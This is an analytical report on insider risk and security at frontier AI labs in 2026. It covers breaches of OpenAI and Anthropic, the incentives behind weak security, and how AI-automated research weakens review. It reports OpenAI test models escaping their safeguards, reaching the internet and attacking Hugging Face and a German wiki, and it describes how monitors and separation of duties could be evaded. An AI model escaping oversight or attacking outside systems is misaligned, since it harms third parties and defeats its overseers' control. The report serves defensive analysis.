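Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, stresses the difference between what a coding agent can read and what it can change or merge. Hacktron showed that an outsider could reach the repository and propose a change, but not that an outsider could get the change accepted, and the researchers say they read no source code. An employee, though, already has roughly the access that Hacktron gained, with a valid account and colleagues who expect pull requests from it.

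OpenAI fixed the flaw on its side about fourteen hours after receiving the first report, and rootxharsh and colleagues praise its speed. It paid them $6,500 and said that its reward programme had explicitly excluded testing of the forum. Widmann told Reuters that the company had thanked the researchers and taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

For *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) spoke to independent researchers who had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. Other flaws would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

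Anthropic had its own break-in in the autumn. Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, tested Anthropic's defences through its reward programme for security researchers. Cathedral's staff tried for several days to get in directly but failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than twelve hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

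Some of those messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models, Inc. Russia reports, citing the Washington Post. A former employee who resigned publicly in September had already complained at the time that discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack was an unjustified risk, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*. The break-in gives his complaint some support, although it doesn't show how much a competitor could have learned from the messages.

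Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off access the same day. It restored the affected services only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

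Both sides have something to gain from their version. Anthropic is preparing to go public, and Cathedral sells security services, including to three federal agencies. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He saw a gap in how Anthropic manages outside software suppliers and thought the company could have done better. Anthropic responded the same day, which is a good sign for its ability to detect intruders. But an employee reading the same Slack channels would have looked normal, because employees are supposed to read them.

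### The repairs of August to November 2026

In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* describes them as product engineers, and TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that the company asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time. A permanent move would change who does security work at OpenAI, while a few weeks of help would mostly clear a backlog.

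OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the sprint, a short and intensive search for flaws, in more detail. More than 250 people worked across more than 100 parts of the company's systems, and they closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. AI agents did much of the searching and wrote all the patches.

OpenAI's other figures show how much sorting such a search requires. The agents identified 37 per cent of their findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5 per cent by running the software. OpenAI puts the rate of false alarms after this testing at 0.81 per cent, and it later reversed 0.53 per cent of the fixes. These are the company's own numbers. They measure how efficiently it handled the flaws it found, so an outsider can't tell from them how many serious flaws remain.

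For insider risk, the bigger limitation is that the published results are about vulnerabilities and patches. Fixing a flaw helps only against employees who would have to exploit it to get beyond their own access, not those whose normal access already includes the file they want. OpenAI doesn't say how many permissions it removed or how many people lost access they didn't need.

OpenAI does say it is looking for such permissions. In *The Defender's Window*, its president, Greg Brockman, sets out a defence plan that includes using AI to find "overly privileged identities", meaning accounts with more access than they should have. He also endorses least privilege and wants systems in which a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. Help Net Security reported on his post on 18 August in *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026).

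This part of the plan would do the most to counter insider threats, and it is also the part that senior people have the most reason to find inconvenient. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. If that is still true, a search for excessive access at OpenAI would have to include the people who direct the search.

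On 2 November, OpenAI announced a second sprint, with Cathedral as a partner. Cathedral had reported its break-in at Anthropic less than a month earlier. OpenAI has also more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws. Larger rewards should attract better researchers, and $6,500 was a small reward for a route into the company's internal code.

At the end of the month, Anthropic took its largest announced step, postponing its newest model so that researchers could develop stronger protections, particularly against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

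The measures differ a great deal in what they would do about a dishonest employee:

| Measure | Main purpose | Effect on insider risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first sprint | Fix software flaws | Small: removes flaws an employee could use to exceed their access |
| OpenAI's second sprint and larger rewards | Find flaws that outsiders could use | Small, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's reviews of internal tools | Find flaws in tools that staff modify | Moderate: makes it harder to weaken a tool unnoticed |
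| OpenAI's search for excessive permissions | Reduce what each account can do | Large, if the company removes what it finds |
| OpenAI's limits on access to sensitive research | Keep project details from staff who don't need them | Large for people outside a project, none for people inside it |
| Anthropic's shutdown and repair of outside software | Close the route Cathedral used | Small |
| Anthropic's planned activity records | Detect threats from staff | Potentially large, if someone acts on the warnings |
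| Anthropic's six-week delay | Strengthen protections, especially against hacking | Depends on how the company uses the time |

Testing how well a lab guards against its own staff would require someone with a valid account to try to leave with a dummy checkpoint, or slip a harmless change into a training run, while the security team worked as usual. A reward programme doesn't test this, because it pays outsiders for getting in.

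## Why does security lag behind capability work?

OpenAI employees were warning their leaders about weak security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but the company's largest known security fixes did not begin until August 2026. The best-supported explanation is that executives did not want to slow down while other labs were close behind. A company also pays the whole cost of its own security but bears only part of the damage from a theft, which adds to the delay. Research culture and a shortage of specialists probably matter less. Nearly all the testimony comes from OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence about the other labs.

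### What employees say they told OpenAI

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to three sources in a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Later that year, after the breach of OpenAI's internal messages, he shared the memo with some board members.

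OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), he said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. Cyber Daily quotes spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that OpenAI appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". She disputed his description of the company's security and said that OpenAI had dealt with the break-in and told the board about it before he joined. If so, the board did not learn of the breach from his memo, though he could still have been right about the weaknesses. These accounts do not show what the board did in response.

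Five people told Reuters that other employees had earlier raised similar concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board. Some of those employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, has made the same complaint under his own name. He wrote on X that AI leaders can't give up speed for security when competition is so tense: "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". This was his view of their priorities, and he did not point to a particular decision.

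Frenkel and colleagues at The New York Times saw messages in which two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no new protections. Months later, models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

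OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also conceded part of the complaint, saying OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security.

David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve model launches, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company in an essay for the Atlantic. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his view that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson was writing about safety in general and said little about theft by staff, but he knew the launch process well.

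Anonymous sources can establish that somebody gave a warning, especially when reporters have seen the messages, but they are weaker evidence about why the company didn't act. Some employees came away from conversations with the impression that management's first concern was competitors, and they may have misread their bosses. Readers can't tell whether the Reuters and Times sources overlap, whether any of them left on bad terms, or how many colleagues disagreed with them. Employees whose bosses fixed the problem have less reason to call a reporter, so ignored warnings are more likely to reach the press than successful ones.

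The Times account is better evidence of motive because the executives themselves gave the release schedule as their reason, but it covers only one dispute. They may also have thought the risk was low, and the published paraphrase of their answer is too short to rule that out. The warning was about AI models escaping from tests rather than about staff, though a company that won't delay a release to monitor its models probably won't do so to monitor its employees.

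### Competition

Competition was already a common explanation in 2024. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, John Carlin, a lawyer and former US Justice Department official, said that some of the smaller companies he advised about spies "just haven't thought about it at all". He thought this was particularly true of companies whose investors wanted a product quickly.

Pressure to launch may explain why a start-up has no insider threat programme, but these programmes can fail even at older companies that have been preparing for longer. Google had invested in counter-espionage for years, according to the same article, yet Linwei Ding still copied its chip and data centre designs for about a year.

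Anthropic's change to a written promise is stronger evidence that competition matters. The company had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explained the change by citing what happens if one developer pauses to add safety measures while others carry on. By this reasoning, how far Anthropic will slow down for safety depends partly on what its competitors do.

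Removing the pledge did not by itself weaken Anthropic's protection of its weights. The company can still choose to slow down, as it did in November when it delayed a model by six weeks, but it no longer promises to pause.

Competition can explain only part of the lag, because firms in other industries compete just as hard and still keep secrets. Aschenbrenner makes this point in Situational Awareness, the essay series he published in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that in an hour's conversation they could give a competitor enough information to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms manage to protect their methods. His evidence is anecdotal. One plausible reason for the difference is that a trading firm starts losing money soon after a competitor copies its strategy, whereas an AI company may never find out that a foreign laboratory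 is using its methods.

Companies facing the same competition may also differ in how well they manage security. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's models have been involved in the largest known number of worrying incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told them that this was partly specific to OpenAI, which "had very bad security", but added that the other companies were not much better. Counts of known incidents are a poor way to compare companies' security, because a company that looks harder for incidents or discloses more of them will appear to have more.

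### Who pays for a theft

Even a selfish company has a reason to protect its AI models, because their theft would harm it. The Gordon-Loeb model, published in 2002, is a way to calculate how much such a company would spend on security.

Let v be the chance of a theft if the company spends nothing on security, and L the loss if it happens. In a simple version of the model, spending an amount z lowers the chance to v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection each dollar buys. The company chooses z to minimise its expected loss plus its spending:

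vL/(az + 1) + z

This total is lowest when one more dollar of spending would save exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

In a hypothetical case, the chance of theft starts at 20 per cent (v = 0.2) and the first $100 million spent on security halves it (a = 1 per $100 million). A second $100 million lowers the chance to 6.7 per cent and a third to 5 per cent, so each $100 million reduces the risk by less than the one before. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $100 billion.

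In units of $100 million, the company's loss is 100, so avL is 20 and its square root is about 4.47. The company should therefore spend about 3.47 units, or $347 million. Society's loss is 1,000 units, and the same calculation gives about $1.31 billion.

| Spending on security | Chance of theft | Company's spending plus expected loss | Society's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $2 billion | $20 billion |
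| $100 million | 10% | $1.1 billion | $10.1 billion |
| $347 million (best for the company) | 4.5% | $0.79 billion | $4.82 billion |
| $1.31 billion (best for society) | 1.4% | $1.46 billion | $2.73 billion |

The company stops spending at $347 million because the next $100 million would lower the risk only to about 3.7 per cent. That reduction is worth more than $800 million to society but only about $82 million to the company, which is less than it would cost. A company can therefore spend the amount that is best for its own finances and still leave the risk about three times as high as the public would want.

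The model leaves out a good deal:

- The attacker never reacts. A foreign intelligence service would probably try harder as the models became more valuable, and might switch from hacking to recruiting staff.
- The company knows v, a and L. In reality nobody has good figures for any of them, and the ones above are made up.
- The company can absorb the whole loss. If a theft did more damage than the company is worth, its owners would lose only what they had invested.
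- Security costs only money. Controls also take up researchers' time.
- The person setting the budget wants to prevent the theft. An executive who planned to misuse a model would not.

The model also doesn't fully explain how the labs have behaved. The fact that others bear most of the harm can explain why a company stops at $347 million, but not why it skips precautions that would pay for themselves. Some useful measures cost little. Carlin recommended that AI companies start by listing their confidential data and who has access to it, and he noted that regional FBI offices would brief them on the threats they faced. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI did not regularly review its internal tools for security until recently. A company looking only after itself would probably have taken these steps.

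### What controls cost in lost time

For a frontier lab, lost time may matter more than money. Suppose strict security controls slow its research by 10 per cent. In a year it then does 10.8 months' worth of work, 1.2 months less than it would have done without them. If it started the year three months ahead of a competitor that has no such controls, it loses 40 per cent of its lead in that year and all of it after two and a half years.

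A theft could also erase the company's lead. Suppose it would erase all three months. If executives care only about the lead, the controls are worth having in the first year only if they lower the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. That is impossible in the invented case above, because the chance was only 20 per cent without them. For a company twelve months ahead, the threshold would be only 10 points. On this reasoning, a company will be less willing to accept slow controls when the race is closer.

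When labs weigh security against capability work, they may not consider espionage by foreign governments at all. If Chinese spies copied OpenAI's methods, OpenAI would be as far ahead of Anthropic as before. The loss would fall mainly on the United States and on anyone harmed by what China did with the methods.

Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each party acts in its own interest and all of them end up worse off. If every American lab accepted a slowdown of, say, 10 per cent for better security, none would fall behind the others, and he argues that the country would do better to keep 90 per cent of its speed than to have everything stolen. He adds that a sudden crackdown late in the race would slow research much more than controls introduced gradually.

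The argument holds for competition between American labs, but his comparison assumes that the controls work. The same essay cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights from a private company that had done everything it could, if China made the theft its top priority. The labs could then lose both the 10 per cent and the weights. The controls might still stop less determined thieves.

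Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent is an illustration. Measuring the real figure would require comparing similar research teams with and without the controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of AI models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are supposed to pause the work.

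Monitoring adds a fifth to the computing power used by the monitored work, but this figure doesn't measure how much it delays research results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the overhead as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high unless everything on the cluster is monitored work. If monitored work used half of the company's computing power, the monitoring would add 10 per cent to the total.

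Controls on staff would also vary in how much they disrupt work. Requiring a second approval to copy model weights interrupts a few people occasionally. Aschenbrenner's list for protection against the strongest states includes several approvals before anyone runs any code and secure rooms for all research staff, which would interrupt everyone every day. Researchers' objections to these daily interruptions are reasonable, but they are a poor reason to go without controls that rarely interrupt anyone.

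### Losses that nobody sees

Executives can see when security work delays this month's schedule, but they can't see the thefts it prevents. A manager looks overcautious after delaying a launch for a threat that never materialises, and can usually get away with skipping the precaution. Managers may therefore neglect security even when a theft would hurt their own company.

If this explanation is right, we would expect companies to start spending on security after a visible loss, even if they already knew about the weakness. Something like this happened at OpenAI after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly copying its models through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did not comment. OODA Loop reports that a person close to OpenAI's security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous"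 and that the company had been "aggressively" expanding its security staff and practices.

OpenAI's change of plan after the DeepSeek episode doesn't prove that its managers had been ignoring invisible risks. The episode suggested that a competitor would go to some trouble to obtain the company's technology, and a careful company would also have reacted to that. But employees had already warned managers that foreign governments could get hold of the company's secrets fairly easily, which makes neglect more likely.

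### Open culture

AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss unfinished work and gain status by publishing. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of this openness to attract staff and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. But it also weakens security, because many employees can read about projects they don't work on. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the Hacktron researchers who broke into OpenAI in July 2026, asked the company why it was using Slack to build its "nuclear Manhattan projects."

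Physicists also argued over secrecy before the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner recounts how Leo Szilard urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, in case Nazi Germany used it. Most rebuffed him, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. The physicists accepted secrecy only as they came to believe that a bomb was possible.

The AI companies' behaviour suggests that culture is not the main obstacle. Aschenbrenner notes that the leading labs no longer publish their advances, as they once routinely did. They stopped being open with competitors when it became commercially costly, but stayed more open inside the company, where it helps people work faster. Scientific habit may explain why researchers dislike restrictions, but not why executives were quicker to enforce the restrictions that protected sales than to enforce others.

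Restricting researchers' access to each other's work still involves a trade-off. A researcher who can't read about a neighbouring project may repeat its mistakes, and some of the best people may prefer to work elsewhere. Nobody appears to have shown how much either effect harms a frontier lab.

### Scarce specialists

Hiring experienced security staff takes longer than writing a policy. OpenAI grew quickly after ChatGPT, and its current chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, joined only in October 2024. Joshua Saxe, an executive at Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a research lab that had "scaled at a blistering pace". His firm works in AI security, so he has some interest in saying so.

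OpenAI's handling of one outside report suggests that its security team was overstretched or badly organised. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded well, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the group $500.

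But OpenAI found plenty of people once it decided that the work was urgent. The engineers it moved to security in August had been doing other work at the company. They could fix software and tighten access, but they would be less useful for work such as spotting an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A shortage of that kind of expertise may last longer.

### The difficulty of proving good security

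A company that spends heavily on security may win little business by it if customers and investors can't tell it from a company that merely claims to be secure. They can test a model's abilities for themselves, but they can't test whether a researcher could steal its weights. Publishing details of the defences as proof could help an attacker.

Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told Axios in 2024 that some organisations don't take espionage seriously, but that attackers also succeed against those that do. Whether an organisation has had a known break-in is therefore weak evidence of how seriously it takes security.

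Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose their own failures. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site in much the same way that another group later attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it, and that employees had known about it for weeks. OpenAI did disclose its role in the Hugging Face attack, but companies have less reason to spend money on preventing incidents if they can keep them quiet.

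If this explanation is right, companies will put more effort into security when someone can check it. So far there is little evidence either way. The explanation helps explain why the commercial rewards for security have been weak, and it applies to every lab, including those with good security.

### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against DePue's claim is that OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each type of work before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement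 learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its Astra model were waiting to move to more secure systems.

OpenAI says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, rather than the work closest to a product. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

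OpenAI made more decisions like this in September. Frenkel and colleagues report that the company announced a pause in training its most advanced models after a new model got past the recently added safeguards and reached the internet. Days later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns.

These decisions show that a frontier lab will sometimes give up speed for security, but not that it gives up enough. A two-week halt to all research would use up about 15 per cent of a three-month lead, and OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training. OpenAI's private incentives had also changed by then. After the Hugging Face attack, the White House and local, state and federal officials were investigating or asking questions, so harm to another company had become a problem for OpenAI too. The Gordon-Loeb model predicts that a company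 will spend more on security in those circumstances.

The pauses were also a response to AI agents, not dishonest employees. Some of the changes help against both threats. OpenAI says it reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when its owner doesn't need them, and improved its collection of security logs. But the pauses are weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would slow down to protect itself from its own staff, because it has not announced a comparable pause after an insider case.

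### Whether incidents or foresight moved the companies

OpenAI identified insider risk as a problem well before it finished improving its defenses. In a plan published in April, it called insider risk a major concern and said it was taking steps to improve access controls, monitoring and the records it could use to check what people had done, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). But when Hacktron broke in three months later, a single employee's account still led to the company's main code repository.

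The Preparedness Framework is better evidence of foresight, since OpenAI wrote it years before the events of 2026. According to Fortune, it had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level, to allow time to work out further protections. In August OpenAI determined that Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

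That is partly convincing, since the test results for Astra would have required action even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face. Still, OpenAI's first halt came straight after the attack and before it announced anything about Astra. Brockman called the incident "a watershed moment for cybersecurity". Before it, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the training and internal deployments it considered most dangerous, and had left out some other work in which models used tools. It widened the coverage afterwards.

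Robinson's criticism matches this sequence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI relies on fixing problems after they emerge, whereas engineers in aviation and nuclear power build in several independent protections. As the article points out, those industries learned much of what they know from disasters that killed thousands of people, so they were reactive too. An AI company can copy their methods without waiting for its own disasters, but it would have to pay for protections against failures that haven't happened yet.

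Publicity may matter as much as the incidents themselves. The Times reported on 29 September how little OpenAI had paid for serious flaws, and TechRadar reported higher rewards about five weeks later. OpenAI announced its second security sprint after Reuters asked it to comment on employees' complaints. The company may have been planning both changes for months, so the timing doesn't prove that the reporting caused either. The German wiki incident would be a good test because it stayed out of the news until September. If OpenAI knew about it before July and changed little, then it took a public attack to make the company act. Employees said only that they had known for weeks, which doesn't establish whether OpenAI knew before July.

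## What changes when AI systems do most of the research?

AI agents already do much of the daily research at Anthropic under human supervision, and an outside review found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If agents take over most of the work, a dishonest employee becomes more dangerous, because people will read a smaller share of the changes, one person will be able to direct as much work as a whole team, and a thief could use a stolen model to build better ones. The agents also have authorised access of their own, which makes them a new kind of insider. AI helps the security team too, and nobody has yet measured which side gains more.

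### How far automation has gone

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic also says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

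According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rated AI's involvement in the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, called "leads", a model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI either collaborates with people or leads in more than 90 per cent of the work, and Anthropic says none of it has reached AL5.

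Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records. They measure how much of the work Claude does, which may differ from how much Claude contributes to progress. A company could hand most of its routine experiments to AI while its researchers still made the decisions that matter most for the next model.

OpenAI has made a similar claim. In *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

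The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its report on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its main index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that number.

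Anthropic had been more cautious in its August Risk Report, which said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two findings are closer than they look, because if AI supplied 80 per cent of the rise to 1.9 times, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is still less than double.

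METR's estimate could still be well off. Its own overall range is 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

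Even a partly redacted outside review is better evidence than a company's word. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case on the risks of automated research and found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample. METR was similarly suspicious of later Slack polls in which employees using the newest internal model guessed that it made them about twelve times as productive.

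People still direct the research, so a doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Claims about how insider risk will change are therefore partly projections from how the labs work now, and they assume that agents take over much more of the work.

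### Fewer people see each change

Having a second person review each code change is one of the main defences against sabotage. That defence is already under strain at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Suppose a team's human reviewers can read 200 changes a day, and AI agents raise the team's output from 200 changes a day to 2,000. If the reviewers pick changes at random, the chance that a person reads a saboteur's edit falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. The company can do better by sending the riskiest changes to people and the rest to AI reviewers, but an employee who knows how the company defines "risky" can try to make edits that don't meet the definition.

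People at Anthropic can look at only a small fraction of what its AI agents do. An automated monitor screens every action before it runs. In August it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

Reviewing only the cases that automated systems rank highest may be the best use of people's time, since no security team could read 100,000 transcripts a week. But it means that security depends mostly on whether those systems rank the right cases at the top. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside test of part of this arrangement, in which Anthropic let David Rein of METR spend three weeks attacking some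 of its monitoring and security systems for agents. He found several new vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems human experts review, and how they review them. For insider risk, that proportion would be more useful than the share of code that Claude writes. Agents could write all of a company's code without weakening its defences much if competent people still checked every change to the training of the next model.

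### What one employee could do with agents

Separation of duties relies on different people holding different permissions. For example, one engineer prepares training data, another runs the training, and a third tests the result. Delaney and colleagues point out that models meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to a company's code, training systems and computing power. If a company gives one agent the permissions of all three engineers to save time, anyone who can instruct that agent has all three sets of permissions.

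Companies can avoid this by giving each agent a separate account for each task, with only the access it needs. The Hacktron break-in, which reached OpenAI's code through one employee's coding agent, shows what can happen otherwise.

Agents could also weaken the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action. If one agent proposes a change and another approves it, the log shows two approvals, but copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the same employee wrote the instructions for both agents, that employee has in effect given both approvals.

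An employee with capable agents could also search an entire code base for valuable methods in an afternoon, whereas Linwei Ding copied files from Google over about a year. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. On average, each employee would then direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do now.

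An employee whose plot needs ten specialists has to recruit them, and any of them may refuse or call the FBI. AI agents would remove much of that obstacle, particularly if the employee can use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

An agent running under an employee's account can open only the files that the account can open, unless it finds a security flaw to exploit. The danger is therefore greatest at companies that give ordinary employees broad access, as OpenAI's staff say their company did with its code. The agent also runs on the company's machines, where it leaves records that people conspiring in person would not.

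### A stolen model that does research

Delaney and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a model capable of research could use it to automate their own AI research. Stealing weights would then bring some of the lasting benefit that used to come only from stealing algorithmic secrets.

How much a thief gains depends on how many chips they have. Anthropic's 30,000 agents need a lot of computing power, and a criminal gang with a few rented servers could run only a handful. A state with large data centres could run many more, so an AI's ability to do research raises the value of stealing it most for the attackers who are hardest to stop.

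Faster progress also makes a stolen model go out of date sooner. If progress doubles in speed, a stolen model falls as far behind in one year as it would have in two. Theft therefore becomes less useful to someone who just wants a good chatbot, though a thief who can use the model to develop its successor may keep up for longer.

The models most worth stealing may also be ones the public doesn't know about. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. METR's review covered three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't judge whether a company protects a model well enough if they don't know the model exists.

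### Infrastructure that changes faster than reviewers can follow

Automated research may also change the systems that the controls run on. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* describes a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI coders, each thinking at 30 times human speed. In the safer version, the agents only use the company's computing cluster. They submit jobs to a scheduler, which assigns the jobs to machines and prevents them from accessing anything they don't have permission to use. In the more dangerous version, the agents also rewrite the scheduler, the operating system and the network software.

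A company could drift towards the second version for ordinary reasons. New chips and network equipment need new code, and rewritten code may run faster. The company may even rush to rebuild everything because it fears that foreign spies know about flaws in the old software.

Companies may also give up protections they already have. Researchers often work in separate software environments so that they don't break each other's work. This separation also helps security, but it wastes some computing power. Redwood expects that companies will want agents to work in shared environments to save that power, which would make it much harder to track how information moves between agents.

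Redwood is unsure how much of this will happen. Its author guesses that most gains in training efficiency will come from code that isn't critical to security, in which case a company could leave the sensitive systems alone. Infrastructure engineers at AI companies could not settle the question, because most had not thought through what this future would involve. A fast rebuild would increase insider risk, because an employee could more easily weaken a control when hundreds of legitimate changes to the same system are waiting for review.

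### How far models advance during a security project

AI models improve while a lab is working on a security project. A common measure of their ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a project lasting *T* months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at about four months, compared with about seven over the longer run. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internally deployed models, reports that the UK government's estimate is four months or less, down from eight.

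| Length of security project | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | about 33,000 times | about 380 times |

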